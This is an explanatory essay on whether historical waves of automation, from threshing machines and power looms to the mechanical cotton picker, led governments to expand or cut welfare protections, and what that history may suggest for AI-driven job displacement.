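# Whether past automation waves widened or eroded welfare states, and what that suggests for AI

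## What counts as a wider or a narrower welfare state

A welfare state is the set of public programmes that protect people against loss of income, sickness and old age, together with the taxes that pay for them. In *Social spending and the welfare state*, the economic historian Peter Lindert counts a welfare state as large if social spending reaches 20% of GDP, an admittedly arbitrary threshold that no country met before the 1960s. Poor relief and then social insurance developed over the same two centuries in which machines, factory closures and foreign competition repeatedly took away work that large numbers of people lived on. The question is whether governments responded to those losses by protecting people more or less, and whether the answer carries over to artificial intelligence, which may displace workers on a larger scale.

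One expectation is that displacement creates demand for protection. People who lose work, or see their neighbours lose it, want benefits, and politicians supply them to win votes. Sociologists after the Second World War held a broader version of this view, known as the logic of industrialism. *Theories of the Welfare State* (Quadagno 1987) describes the theory's reasoning. Industrial growth weakens the family as a source of support and makes some people's labour surplus, older institutions cannot cope, and the state expands "more or less automatically". The surplus people in this account are mostly the very young, the old, the sick and the disabled, so extending it to a healthy weaver whose trade has disappeared takes a further step. The account also leaves out the politics of passing welfare laws.

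The rival expectation is that displacement weakens both the political support and the tax revenue that sustain welfare states. If welfare states grew because workers organized in unions and then in parties that won elections, which is roughly what Quadagno calls the social democratic model, then anything that shrinks the organized workforce also removes defenders of the benefits. By this reasoning, welfare states should be "in deep trouble" as unions and left parties shrink. The political scientist Paul Pierson, quoted in *Political Partisanship and Welfare State Reform in Advanced Industrial Societies* (Allan and Scruggs 2004), spelled out that implication in order to dispute it. Displacement may also reduce revenue, since displaced workers stop paying income tax and social contributions just as they begin to claim benefits. However, *Shifting Tides* (Barr 2018) notes that AI could raise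 growth and so enlarge the tax base. It is less clear whether governments could tax the extra income if it went to the owners of machines rather than to wage earners.

Both expectations could hold, in different periods or for different programmes. The displacement itself came in waves that overlap:

- Mechanization of farming and industry, from the late eighteenth century to the middle of the twentieth: threshing machines and power looms, later tractors and assembly lines.
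- Deindustrialization, from the 1960s: a lasting fall in the share of people employed in industry.
- Offshoring and import competition, from the 1990s: firms moved production or services abroad, or lost customers to foreign producers.
- Computers and industrial robots, spreading since the 1980s: machines took over routine work, meaning work that follows explicit rules.
- AI, on a large scale only since the early 2020s: software now does tasks that nobody could write down as rules, including much office and professional work.

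Deindustrialization is the odd item here. It is an outcome, and machines, trade and changing tastes all contribute to it.

### Four measures

Researchers mostly use one of four yardsticks for a welfare state: spending as a share of GDP, generosity, coverage and conditionality.

Spending is the measure with the longest record; Lindert's series goes back to 1820. It counts money that governments collect and pay out, before subtracting any tax that recipients pay on their benefits. It usually leaves out education, farm subsidies and the wages on public works schemes, so it can miss the support a government gives by propping up crop prices or hiring the unemployed to build roads. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, reports in *Social spending* that public social spending in 2024 was just over 30% of GDP in Austria, Finland and France, and 15% or less in Ireland, Mexico and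 several others.

Generosity is what an entitled person receives. It is usually measured by the replacement rate, the benefit as a share of the previous wage, and taxes can change that rate considerably. In Allan and Scruggs's example, unemployment benefits in 1997 before tax came to 97% of an average production worker's take-home pay in Denmark, 76% in Canada and 65% in Belgium. After tax, all three countries replaced between 63 and 66%. Allan and Scruggs therefore use a net measure. They annualize the benefit for the first six months, subtract the tax due, and divide by the worker's net wage. This measure doesn't capture what a person receives after the sixth month. *The end of welfare states as we know them?* (Sowula, Gehrig and colleagues, 2023) uses a broader index for unemployment insurance and sick pay. It adds how long the benefit lasts, how long a person must have worked to qualify,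 how many days they wait for the first payment, and what share of the labour force is insured.

That last item is coverage, the share of people a programme protects. It can mean the share of workers who are insured or the share of unemployed people who receive benefits. These differ because an insured worker can lose a job and still get nothing, for example because their work record is too short. The OECD's *Social Benefit Recipients Database* uses the second meaning, dividing the number of people drawing unemployment benefits by the number of unemployed. The result can exceed 100% because some recipients do not meet the statistical definition of unemployment. The series stops at 2018 and the project is on hold, which limits its use for tracking how AI affects coverage.

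Conditionality means rules that make a benefit depend on job search, training or work, with penalties for people who do not comply. *Comparative assessment of activation requirements for unemployment and minimum income benefit recipients* (Mroczka, Pacifico and Chen) scores countries on how often claimants must report their job search, which job offers they may refuse, and what sanctions follow. Strict conditions can shrink coverage. The OECD's *How strict are activation requirements for unemployment and minimum income benefit recipients* warns that they discourage some people from applying, including some who most need the money.

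Governments adjust coverage, benefit levels and conditions separately. The OECD's *Unemployment, sickness and disability benefits*, which draws on a 2026 survey of savings measures, has several examples. Korea now makes people with repeated claims report their job search every two weeks instead of every four for the first six weeks, but has not changed the benefit itself. New Zealand has narrowed coverage by withdrawing certain benefits from single 18- and 19-year-olds whose parents can support them. A Slovak savings package keeps unemployment benefit at 50% for three months, then lowers it to 40, 30 and 20% in the next three, so the headline rate is still 50% but the six-month average falls to 40%. Britain is cutting a means-tested disability payment from the equivalent of €112 a week to €58 for new claimants only, so the average payment will fall gradually as they replace existing claimants.

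### Why spending can rise while benefits fall

Total spending on a benefit equals the number of recipients times the average benefit. GDP equals the number of people in the country times GDP per head. Dividing one by the other gives an identity, an equation that holds by definition:

spending ÷ GDP = share of people receiving the benefit × (average benefit ÷ GDP per head)

Suppose 5% of people receive a benefit worth 40% of GDP per head. Spending is 0.05 × 0.40, or 2% of GDP. Then factories close, the share of recipients doubles to 10%, and the government lowers the benefit to 30% of GDP per head to limit the cost. Spending is now 0.10 × 0.30, or 3% of GDP. Spending has risen by half, while the benefit has fallen by a quarter. A researcher who measures spending will correctly record an expansion, and one who measures benefit levels will correctly record a cut.

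Spending can rise even when the government cuts a benefit, if enough new people claim it. With GDP and population constant, spending rises after a cut of a fraction c if the number of recipients grows by more than c ÷ (1 − c). For a cut of a quarter, the number must grow by more than a third, and for a cut of half, it must more than double. Allan and Scruggs use a simpler rule, that the percentage growth in recipients must exceed the percentage cut, which is approximately right for small changes. Their example is the British recession of the early 1980s, when spending grew while the government was cutting entitlements.

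The identity also gives a quick estimate of what a proposal would cost. A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no work requirement or means test, so its cost depends only on the size of the payment. A payment of a fifth of GDP per head would cost a fifth of GDP, about what OECD governments spent on all their social programmes in 2019.

Both factors can be broken down further. The share of people receiving a benefit is the share in need times the fraction of those in need whom the programme reaches. The average benefit relative to GDP per head is the replacement rate times the previous wage relative to GDP per head. Legislators can set the programme's reach and the replacement rate, but need and wages mostly change without them. Suppose the replacement rate stays at 50% while the typical wage falls from 100% to 80% of GDP per head because more of the national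 income goes to profits. The benefit then falls from 50% to 40% of GDP per head without any change in the law. This could matter a good deal if AI shifts income from wages to profits.

Official forecasters use the same kind of breakdown for pensions. Moshammer and Schroth (2024), in *Ageing cost projections*, report that the growing number of old people alone would add 6.2 percentage points of GDP to euro area pension spending by 2070. Lower pensions relative to wages offset 2.9 points of this, a smaller share of older people drawing a pension offsets 1.3, and longer careers and higher employment offset 1.1. The net rise is less than one point, so the spending measure barely changes even though pensions fall considerably relative to wages.

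A change in GDP can also change the ratio. During the pandemic in 2020, average public social spending in the OECD jumped from 20% to 23% of GDP. Extra spending accounted for more than 80% of the rise, and a smaller economy for the rest. By 2022 the ratio had fallen to an estimated 20.5%.

None of these calculations measures what political scientists call policy drift, in which the rules stay the same while people's lives change. Barr points out that fewer workers now have an unbroken record of employment, so a system that collects contributions through employers protects fewer people than it used to. For this reason, Sowula and colleagues argue that researchers should look at poverty and inequality as well as budgets and rules. That seems right, though poverty also depends on wages and family structure, so it is a poor guide to what a government decided.

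Scholars disagree about what they are trying to explain when they study changes in the welfare state, which they call the "dependent variable problem". Kına and Yörük (2021) describe a shift among researchers from studying spending towards studying people's legal rights. Rights are the better guide to how governments respond to displacement. "Expansion" is most useful as a name for a change in law or administration that makes protection wider or more generous, and "retrenchment" for one that makes it narrower or less generous. Spending that rises because more people are out of work counts as neither. Nor does a survey in which voters say they want more protection, because what people want, what governments spend and what a person can legally claim often differ.

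### Insurance and redistribution

Programmes differ in who can claim. Social insurance, such as unemployment insurance and most public pensions, pays benefits that people have earned through past contributions. Means-tested assistance goes only to people whose income and assets fall below a limit. Some benefits require neither contributions nor a means test, like the flat-rate pensions that several countries pay to everyone above a certain age who has lived there long enough. Health care and training are provided as services rather than cash. A worker who loses a job may move from unemployment insurance to assistance for people whose insurance has run out, and then to a minimum income. If a government shortens the insurance period, much of the cost can therefore shift to assistance.

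The programmes serve two purposes. Barr (2001), in *The Welfare State as Piggy Bank*, calls them the "Robin Hood" function, which relieves poverty and redistributes from rich to poor, and the "piggy bank" function, which provides insurance and moves income from one part of a person's life to another. Barr argues that the piggy bank would still be necessary if poverty vanished. Private insurers do badly at covering unemployment because they cannot tell which applicants are likely to lose their jobs. They also need past data to estimate the odds, which exist for car accidents but not for a new technology. A government can put everyone into a single pool and change the contributions later if it guessed wrong.

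The distinction between insurance and redistribution affects who has a reason to support each. A well-paid accountant who feels safe gains little from redistribution, but one who fears being replaced by software has a selfish reason to want good unemployment insurance, and may want it tied to past earnings. That reason holds only while people do not know who will lose. Once it is clear that the losers are, for example, translators and not plumbers, new cover for translators is a transfer that plumbers pay for, and plumbers may vote against it. Real programmes mix the two purposes (a pension scheme can have both earnings-related benefits and a guaranteed minimum), so one reform can add insurance and reduce redistribution.

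### Finding the cause

Jobs lost to technology are hard to distinguish from jobs lost to trade. A furniture factory that laid off 200 people in 2003, for example, might have been affected by both. Cheap imports push down the price of its tables, so the owners buy computer-controlled saws, which need fewer operators. A year later they move the upholstery abroad, which is possible only because computers let them run a plant from a distance. The employment records show 200 lay-offs, but not how many were due to each cause. Routine factory work was easy to automate and easy to relocate, so both pressures fell on the same workers in the same towns and decades. Researchers try to separate the two effects by comparing places whose industries bought many robots with places whose industries faced many imports. This helps, but the effects still overlap because some firms bought robots in response to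 imports.

Cause and effect are also hard to establish by comparing whole countries. If the countries that lost the most industrial jobs also spent the most on benefits, the lost jobs might be the reason, but those countries might also have been richer, had older populations or had stronger unions. Benefits can also contribute to job losses. Where payroll taxes fund generous benefits, labour costs more and firms have more reason to buy machines, and a good early-retirement scheme makes it easier to close a plant. The number of countries is also small. Allan and Scruggs compare 18, and most of them went through the same oil shocks and recessions at about the same time, so they provide fewer than 18 independent cases. Comparing districts within one country reduces some of these problems, because the districts share a government and laws. But when national law fixes the benefits, researchers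 can learn from such a comparison how displacement changes votes, and very little about whether it changes the law.

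## Mechanization and political power in Europe before 1914

In England before 1834, benefits differed from place to place even though one national law governed them. Acts of 1598 and 1601, the basis of the Poor Law, obliged each parish to tax property and support residents who could not support themselves, but left most of the details to the parish. According to the economic historian George Boyer, spending on relief rose from 1.0% of GDP around 1750 to 2.7% around 1820. Recipients had mostly been old people, orphans and widows, but by 1820 nearly two-thirds of those in the rural south and east were male, and many were farm labourers without work in winter. In years when bread was expensive, southern magistrates also guaranteed families a minimum income based on the price of bread and the size of the family, which historians call the Speenhamland system.

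Labourers did not win any of this by voting. The farmers who employed them ran the parish, and relief suited those farmers. In an essay for Econlib, an economics website, the same historian sets out their choices. A grain farmer needed many hands at harvest and few in January. The farmer could pay workers all year, or pay harvest wages high enough to last the winter, or lay people off and let the parish keep them until spring. Laying them off was cheapest, because shopkeepers, artisans and family farmers paid part of the tax. Large property holders had up to six votes each in parish elections, so they usually got their way. In 1802–03 about 23% of the people of Sussex, a grain county, received relief, against less than 7% in Lancashire, where textile mills were hiring. Workers with no power of their own could evidently get help if somebody powerful gained from it. (Landowners in the American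 South, who also wanted cheap seasonal labour, later pulled the other way and kept farm workers out of federal programmes.)

Machines had only a small part in this growth. Real wages of farm labourers in fifteen southern grain counties fell by 19% between the late 1760s and 1795. Farmers also switched from livestock to grain, which left less winter work, and women and children lost earnings from cottage industries such as wool spinning. Spinning machines probably caused some of the loss in cottage earnings. Relief was already high when the machine that mattered most to southern labourers arrived.

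### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Threshing separates grain from its husks. Labourers did it by hand with a wooden flail, and the work provided up to half of their winter income. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, but it was expensive and unreliable at first and spread quickly only after 1810. Horse-driven machines raised output per worker about fivefold.

In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to riot. More than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting and machine-breaking followed in 45 counties over the next two years, many of them announced in letters signed with the fictitious name "Captain Swing". The army put the riots down and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

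A bad harvest, news of revolutions in France and Belgium, and resentment of how parishes ran relief fed the unrest. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tried to isolate the machines' contribution. They searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for advertisements that mentioned threshing machines, added machines listed in official farming surveys, and matched the results to riots in 9,674 parishes. The probability of a riot was 13.6% in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% in those with at least one. Winter unemployment was also about two percentage points higher where machines had spread, while summer unemployment was about the same.

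Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, so a simple comparison of parishes could understate the machines' effect on riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as an instrument, since it affected how many machines a parish had but should not have affected riots in any other way. Wheat was the only grain worth threshing by machine, and British farmers preferred to sow it on light soils. Parishes entirely on heavy clay had about half as many machines as parishes with none. Heavy soil did not predict unrest before 1830 and was not correlated with poor rates, which supports the method. Using the instrument, they estimate that each extra machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 more riots, compared with 0.35 to 0.39 in the ordinary regression.

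Most of that gap probably exists because newspaper advertisements missed many machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, only 36 of which had ever appeared in the advertisements. If newspapers recorded about one machine in nine everywhere, the effect per real machine falls to roughly 0.7 riots, which is still large compared with the average of 0.3 riots per parish. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

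The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest to a manufacturing town as in the remoter half. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, which left labourers fewer other ways to feed themselves. Caprettini and Voth treat these comparisons as suggestive because the soil instrument is too weak in the smaller samples. The comparisons fit a simple account in which displaced labourers set fire to ricks when they couldn't leave for a mill town.

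### The handloom weavers

Weavers in the textile districts had more to lose than farm labourers and tried harder to use Parliament. Cheap machine-spun yarn had created a boom for home weavers from roughly 1780 to 1800. Allen (2018), in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom*, argues that weavers' high earnings helped end the boom by making it profitable to develop even a rather inefficient power loom. Weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024).

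The weavers mostly asked for a legal minimum wage. In 1808 the MP George Rose moved a bill to limit the fall in cotton weavers' wages and told the House that the employers had agreed to it, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. The next year cotton workers from Lancaster petitioned for a minimum wage, and Hansard records an MP replying that fixing the price of labour would be the "most ruinous principle" any country could adopt. This view had only recently become orthodox. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older history, notes that a minimum-wage bill had passed its second reading in 1795 without opposition.

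John Maxwell, a Scottish MP, tried again in the 1830s. He obtained a committee of inquiry, which recommended a minimum wage, and in 1835 he asked leave to bring in a bill. Hansard's *Hand-loom Weavers* records his main example, a weaver whose weekly earnings fell from 26 or 27 shillings in 1797 to 5s. 6d. in 1834, while his working day grew by two hours. The flour his wage could buy fell from 281 pounds to 81. One witness chosen by an advocate is weak evidence of average earnings, but the fall is consistent with the wage series. The trade minister, Charles Poulett Thomson, answered that a minimum wage could not remedy any of the causes the committee had named, which included machinery, taxes and foreign competition. He said that if Parliament regulated wages in one trade, it would have to regulate them in all, and prices too.

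Supporters of the bill could fairly reply that Parliament already helped other groups. The Corn Laws protected landowners by keeping out cheap foreign grain, and Parliament had just voted £20 million to compensate West Indian slave owners for abolition. One MP offered to second a grant of the same size for the weavers. Parliament was used to the idea of compensating people for a loss, but it applied the idea to people with influence and never gave the weavers a minimum wage. Fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832, and for most of the weavers' decline the law had also stopped workers from bargaining collectively.

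### Why relief became harsher in 1834

In 1832 the government appointed a Royal Commission on the Poor Laws. Its report, written by Nassau Senior and Edwin Chadwick, recommended in March 1834 that parishes stop giving relief at home to able-bodied people and their families. They should get help only in a workhouse, in conditions worse than those of the lowest-paid independent labourer, a rule the report called "less eligibility". Parliament passed the Poor Law Amendment Act within months. The Act grouped parishes into unions under a central commission, and by 1839 most rural unions had built workhouses or were building them. Real relief spending per head fell by 43% between 1831 and 1841.

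According to Boyer's survey, historians still disagree about how many Poor Law unions evaded the rules and went on paying unemployed men at home, partly because workhouses cost more. Even so, the legal change was a retrenchment, and it came just after the largest wave of machine-breaking in English history, which raises the question of whether mechanization caused it.

Relief costs are the obvious alternative explanation for the reform. Machines explain little of the bill that taxpayers complained about, because real spending per head had already more than doubled between 1750 and 1803, when threshing machines were rare. But costs do not explain the date of the reform very well. If cost alone had moved Parliament, reform would have made more sense around 1820, when spending peaked. Spending had fallen to 2.0% of GDP by 1831. Real spending per head rose by almost a fifth in the late 1820s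 but did not return to its peak.

Economic doctrine explains the content better. From 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that guaranteed relief discouraged saving, that child allowances encouraged labourers to marry before they could support a family, and that the Poor Laws therefore created the poor they maintained. David Ricardo wanted to abolish relief gradually. In the third edition of his *Principles*, in 1821, he added a chapter conceding that machinery could harm workers, but he kept his attack on the Poor Laws. So an economist could accept that machines destroyed jobs and still think relief made things worse. By 1830 the Whigs and the Tories, the two main factions in Parliament, agreed that the Poor Law needed reform.

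The riots help explain the timing of the Poor Law reform. They frightened people who had tolerated an expensive system because it was supposed to keep the countryside quiet, and the commission followed within two years. Mechanization therefore seems to have affected the timing of the reform much more than its content. This is a judgement based on the order of events rather than an estimate, because the new law applied to all of England and left no exempt parishes for comparison.

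In this case, fear of displaced workers led the state to use soldiers and workhouses. Half a century later, a similar fear in Germany contributed to the first social insurance programs.

### From poor relief to social insurance

Germany passed laws creating sickness insurance in 1883, accident insurance in 1884 and old-age and disability pensions in 1889, under its conservative chancellor Otto von Bismarck. Korpi (2006), in *Power Resources and Employer-Centered Approaches in Explanations of Welfare States*, describes these laws as a response by state elites to the "Worker Question", the threat to the social order from a growing industrial working class and its new socialist parties. In keeping with that purpose, different occupations had separate schemes with their own benefits and financing, which gave workers less reason to see themselves as one class. Employers and workers ran the schemes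 together, and benefits rose with earnings to attract better-paid workers.

Accident insurance dealt with a different danger of mechanization, injury. Previously, a worker who lost a hand in a machine generally had to sue and prove that the employer was at fault. Under accident compensation, the employer or an insurer paid regardless of who was at fault, and the employer faced fewer lawsuits. Britain adopted this principle for a list of dangerous industries in 1897, and France followed in 1898. Employers disliked accident insurance less than other social insurance. Korpi suggests that accidents caused ill will among workers and neighbours, and that a common scheme stopped careless firms from undercutting careful ones.

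In most of Europe, then, the earliest social insurance protected people who worked at machines but not people who had lost their jobs to them.

British governments had meanwhile made the Poor Law even harsher. In the 1870s poor law unions cut back relief at home for all kinds of claimants, and the number receiving it fell by a third in five years without any new regulation. By 1900 many poor people avoided applying. In York that year 3,451 people received poor relief, while a survey counted 7,230 in severe poverty. Between 1906 and 1911 a Liberal government introduced benefits outside the Poor Law: free school meals for needy children, pensions for poor people over 70, and national insurance against sickness and unemployment. Unemployment insurance at first covered only a few trades, such as shipbuilding and engineering, where employment rose and fell with the business cycle. Parliament extended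 it to most workers in 1920 but excluded farm labourers and domestic servants.

By 1911, British shipyard workers had means of political influence that weavers had lacked in 1811. Reforms in 1867 and 1884 had given most men the vote, unions were legal, and the Labour Party had won 29 seats in 1906. But Britain was also far richer by then, so the contrast alone does not prove that the state treated shipyard workers differently because of their influence.

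### Need, organized labour or fear of unrest

Scholars usually attribute the rise of social insurance to industrial need, the strength of labour or concessions from worried elites. These explanations imply different dates for the first laws. If industrialization creates a need that states automatically meet, the most industrial countries should have legislated first, and countries that industrialized later should have done so at about the same stage of development. If organized workers win protection, the laws should have come after workers gained the vote, strong unions and, above all, left-wing governments. If elites grant protection to prevent unrest, the laws should have come earlier, when workers seemed dangerous but did not yet govern.

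Industrial need is the weakest explanation for the early welfare states. Britain industrialized before Germany but adopted national sickness insurance 28 years after Germany did. Quadagno reviews a study by David Collier and Richard Messick of 59 non-socialist countries, in which the least modernized had fewer than one worker in twenty in industry, and incomes below $51 a head, when they set up their first schemes. Later adopters generally started at lower levels of development. Collier and Messick thought the governments of these countries saw social insurance as an easy way to tax citizens and weaken labour movements. A defender of the need explanation could answer that late adopters copied a model that industrial countries had invented because they needed it. The theory would then still explain the pioneers, but it could not predict when other countries would act.

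The labour explanation is known as power resources theory, and the sociologist Walter Korpi is its best-known proponent. People with the greatest risk of unemployment, injury and poverty tend to have the least money to cope with them, so they have reason to want state protection. Their main asset is their capacity to work, which gives each of them little power individually, whereas a few people can own a large share of capital. Workers therefore depend on collective action through unions and parties, and a country's level of protection should depend on how far they reduce their disadvantage. The argument assumes that employers need their labour, and AI could weaken that leverage.

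The theory fits later expansion better than the first laws. France passed its first major package of social insurance only in 1928, around the time of its first brief centre-left cabinets. Another study in Quadagno's review, of 39 countries, finds that strong socialist parties or unions contributed indirectly to the growth of welfare administration. In 1880s Germany, however, socialists were far from power and Bismarck was trying to suppress their party. Korpi accepts this and treats the early laws as partly a reaction to labour. In Europe, socialist parties typically formed before the first social insurance laws passed. That sequence fits the labour explanation and the fear explanation equally well, but it is weak evidence for either because industrialization could have produced the parties and the laws separately.

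Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson developed the fear explanation into a theory of the franchise. An elite facing a possible revolution could promise benefits to the poor, but the poor may not accept the promise because they know the elite can take the benefits back once the crowds disperse. Giving them the vote is more credible, because it is hard to reverse and lets them defend redistribution after the danger has passed. On this view, a temporary threat should lead first to a wider franchise and then to more redistribution.

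The Reform Act of 1832 is a test of the first step. In *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) counted the Swing riots within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies and compared the general elections before and after the main wave. Candidates who favoured reform gained more where more riots had occurred nearby. In the simplest estimates, the riots account for about half of the reformers' gain in seats. When Aidt and Franck used travel time from Sevenoaks, where the riots started, as an instrument, the estimated effects were two to five times as large. In *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, Aidt, Leon and colleagues find that credible threats also preceded franchise reform elsewhere in nineteenth-century Europe.

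Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, re-examines the British result and rejects it. Saiegh argues that the large instrumental estimates are an artefact of the original model's assumptions that each extra riot has the same effect and that all constituencies respond alike. Saiegh concludes that the evidence doesn't support the claim that riots carried the Reform Bill or that fear of revolution moved voters. The simple correlation between riots and votes remains, but it is weak evidence on its own.

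The second step failed in 1832 in any case. The Act raised the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, but the new voters were householders and tenants with property above a set value, so farm labourers still could not vote. These new voters paid poor rates and did not expect to need relief, and two years later the Parliament they had helped to elect cut relief. A wider franchise should increase protection only if it includes people who would use that protection.

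Bismarck's laws do not follow the theory's order either, since German men could already vote in national elections. He offered benefits in place of further political power. Insurance may have had some of the credibility that Acemoglu and Robinson attribute to the franchise. Workers had paid for the benefits and their representatives helped run them, which makes them harder for a government to withdraw than a dole.

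### Whether employers wanted it

From the 1990s several political scientists argued that employers had promoted welfare programs, rather than opposing them or standing by as the accounts above imply. Peter Swenson found that alliances between employers and workers in the same industry were behind major reforms in Sweden and the United States. Isabela Mares, and a group around Peter Hall and David Soskice, suggested that some firms have a reason to support unemployment insurance because they need workers with skills that are useless elsewhere, such as running one particular kind of machine. Workers will hesitate to spend years learning such a skill if a lay-off would make it worthless. Unemployment insurance reduces that risk, so firms that depend on specific skills should want it, and want benefits that rise with wages.

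Korpi replied that these scholars had mistaken employers' consent to reforms for a desire for them. He distinguished protagonists, who put a reform on the agenda, from consenters, who accept it once it looks unavoidable, and antagonists, who oppose it to the end. An employers' federation that signs a compromise after losing an election reveals little about what it wanted at the start. The case studies support him on this point. Mares concluded that employers in France and Germany did not set the agenda, except on German accident insurance, and Swenson wrote that employers were rarely the driving force.

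Korpi also compared three programmes for short absences from work. If employers cared most about protecting skills, unemployment insurance should have come early and paid well. If they mainly wanted to keep wages down, they should have resisted it, because a worker with a decent benefit can refuse a bad job. The table shows the average order in which twelve European countries first legislated for each programme, and the after-tax benefit each programme paid an average production worker between 1950 and 1990. On the Hall and Soskice account, firms depend most on specific skills in coordinated economies, such as Germany and Sweden. Liberal economies include Britain and the United States.

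| Programme | Average place in order of adoption | Replacement rate, coordinated economies | Replacement rate, liberal economies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work accidents | 1.2 | 71% | 56% |
| Sickness | 2.2 | 65% | 28% |
| Unemployment | 2.8 | 47% | 31% |

None of these countries started with unemployment insurance, and most added it last. It also paid least in the coordinated economies, where employers supposedly valued it most. This counts heavily against the skills argument, though it doesn't show that employer resistance fully explains the delay. Unemployment is harder to insure than injury because a slump puts many people out of work at once and officials cannot easily tell whether a claimant is looking for a job. Even without employer resistance, governments might have started with accident insurance.

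The English parishes are an awkward case for Korpi's general claim. Farmers there promoted a generous benefit for people without work, which made them protagonists by any definition. But they wanted a subsidy for seasonal labour, and the benefit depended on their still needing those labourers at harvest. A weaver whose trade had permanently disappeared was no longer useful to a former employer, and a labourer whose winter work was now done by a machine was useful only during the few weeks of harvest.

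## Depression, farm machinery and the automation scare in the United States

Americans worried about machines taking their jobs in the 1930s and again in the early 1960s. About a quarter of the labour force was out of work in 1933, while unemployment in 1961 peaked at about 7%. Congress created national social insurance during the Depression, but it responded directly to the later fear of automation by paying for training. Between the two scares, the mechanical cotton picker replaced most southern field hands, and it may also have weakened their employers' resistance to federal welfare.

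### The Depression and the Social Security Act

In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes popularized the term "technological unemployment" for what happens when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. Two years later a group of engineers called the Technocrats won wide publicity in the United States with a similar warning.

Machines are a poor explanation for most of the job losses after 1929. A firm that replaces workers with machines can produce as much as before, but American output fell by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933. Firms dismissed people mostly because they could not sell what those people made. Fast productivity growth did not coincide with mass unemployment either. According to *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, output per hour grew by 2% a year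 in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and by 3.2% a year from 1947 to 1965, when unemployment was far lower. The earlier average could hide faster growth during the 1930s, in which case machines may have kept some people out of work once output recovered.

Francis Townsend, a California doctor, won millions of supporters for a proposed federal pension of $200 a month for everyone over 60 who gave up paid work and spent the money within the month. He expected retirements to free jobs for younger people and the spending to create more. About 10 million Americans were over 60, so the plan would have cost some $24 billion a year, roughly half the national income.

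President Franklin Roosevelt's Committee on Economic Security, which designed the Social Security Act, wanted "the assurance of an adequate income to each human being" at every age and in sickness (quoted by the National Academy of Social Insurance). This aim was broader than replacing jobs lost to machines. The Act of 1935 gave states federal money for means-tested assistance to the elderly. It also created a federal pension for people who had contributed during their working lives and led the states to set up unemployment insurance, which only Wisconsin had done before. Unemployment benefits were temporary, so they suited a steelworker waiting for the mill to reopen better than someone whose trade had disappeared.

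Pensions came closest to a response to displacement, because they let older workers leave the labour market. Edwin Witte, the committee's director, recalled that Congress was most interested in assistance for people who were already old. Townsend's campaign probably explains part of that interest. But American farms and factories had been adopting machines for a century before Congress insured anyone against unemployment, and Congress acted only when a slump had put millions out of work. The slump therefore explains most of the Act's timing and much of its content.

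The new federal pension covered only about half of all workers. Farm labourers and domestic servants were the largest groups left out. These occupations employed 65% of Black workers and 27% of white workers in the 1930 census, but about three-quarters of the people in them, 11.5 million, were white. Many historians conclude that southern Democrats demanded the exclusion to keep Black workers dependent on low-paid jobs. In *The Decision to Exclude Agricultural and Domestic Workers* (2010), DeWitt, a historian at the Social Security Administration, disputes this by tracing who proposed the exclusion. The staff of the Committee on Economic Security wanted to cover only industrial workers, but Harry Hopkins, who ran federal emergency relief, persuaded the committee to cover everyone. Treasury officials then objected that they could not collect payroll taxes from farms and households, and a House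 committee accepted their advice almost without dissent. DeWitt adds that a pension payable decades later would not have given farm workers a reason to quit at the time.

Unemployment insurance is different because it could have let farm hands refuse low pay between harvests. Yet Rodems and Shaefer, in *Left Out*, also doubt that southern legislators engineered the exclusion of farm workers from this program. Comparable foreign schemes had all omitted farm and domestic workers at first, and the American experts knew it. Some southerners argued for including farm workers. Senator Tom Connally of Texas complained that these workers would pay for the scheme through higher prices and get nothing back. Covering them would have been hard to administer, but that difficulty was not decisive. Advisers from the International Labour Office had suggested a system in which employers put stamps in a worker's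 passbook, and Britain brought farm workers into unemployment insurance in 1936.

The records show who suggested the exclusions more clearly than why Congress accepted them so readily. Southern members fought other parts of the bill. They objected to a federal rule that assistance to the elderly should be enough for "decency and health", and Witte thought some of them feared federal interference in how their states treated Black residents. Perea, in *The Echoes of Slavery*, argues that racism lay behind the exclusion of the same occupations from the labour relations law of 1935. In Korpi's terms, southern legislators look like consenters to the insurance exclusions and antagonists of federal standards. The exclusions mattered a great deal once machines began to replace cotton pickers. Congress did not extend unemployment insurance even to workers on large farms until 1976.

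### The cotton picker and southern votes

English farmers in 1800 had welcomed relief for their labourers because they controlled the parish that paid it. Southern planters opposed relief from Washington, which they could not control so easily. Alston and Ferrie (1993), in *Paternalism in Agricultural Labor Contracts in the U.S. South*, explain this opposition by the way planters grew cotton. Before mechanization, cotton needed many workers spread over large plantations, and it was expensive to supervise them or replace those who left. In addition to a wage or a share of the crop, planters therefore gave workers credit, medical care, some help in old age, and protection from violence and hostile courts, and expected loyal work in return. The protection was especially valuable to Black workers, who could not rely on the law.

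Federal benefits would have given workers some of what planters provided and weakened their reason to be loyal. Planters had the power to prevent this. The Democratic Party faced little competition in the South, so its members of Congress kept their seats for decades, and Congress gave committee chairs to its longest-serving members. Once a machine could pick cotton, planters needed few workers, gained little from looking after them, and could let the government bear the cost of those who were old or unemployed. According to this account, southern committee chairs then stopped blocking welfare bills.

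The dates roughly fit. People picked nearly all American cotton by hand at the end of the Second World War, and machines picked nearly all of it by the end of the 1960s. In 1964 southern-dominated committees approved both a permanent food stamp programme and the Economic Opportunity Act, the central law of President Lyndon Johnson's War on Poverty. The House passed the Economic Opportunity Act by 226 to 185. Democrats voted for it by 204 to 40, with southern Democrats split, according to Fascinating Politics' *How They Voted* (2024). Six months earlier, southern Democrats had cast 92 votes against the Civil Rights Act. If as many had opposed the anti-poverty bill, it would have failed.

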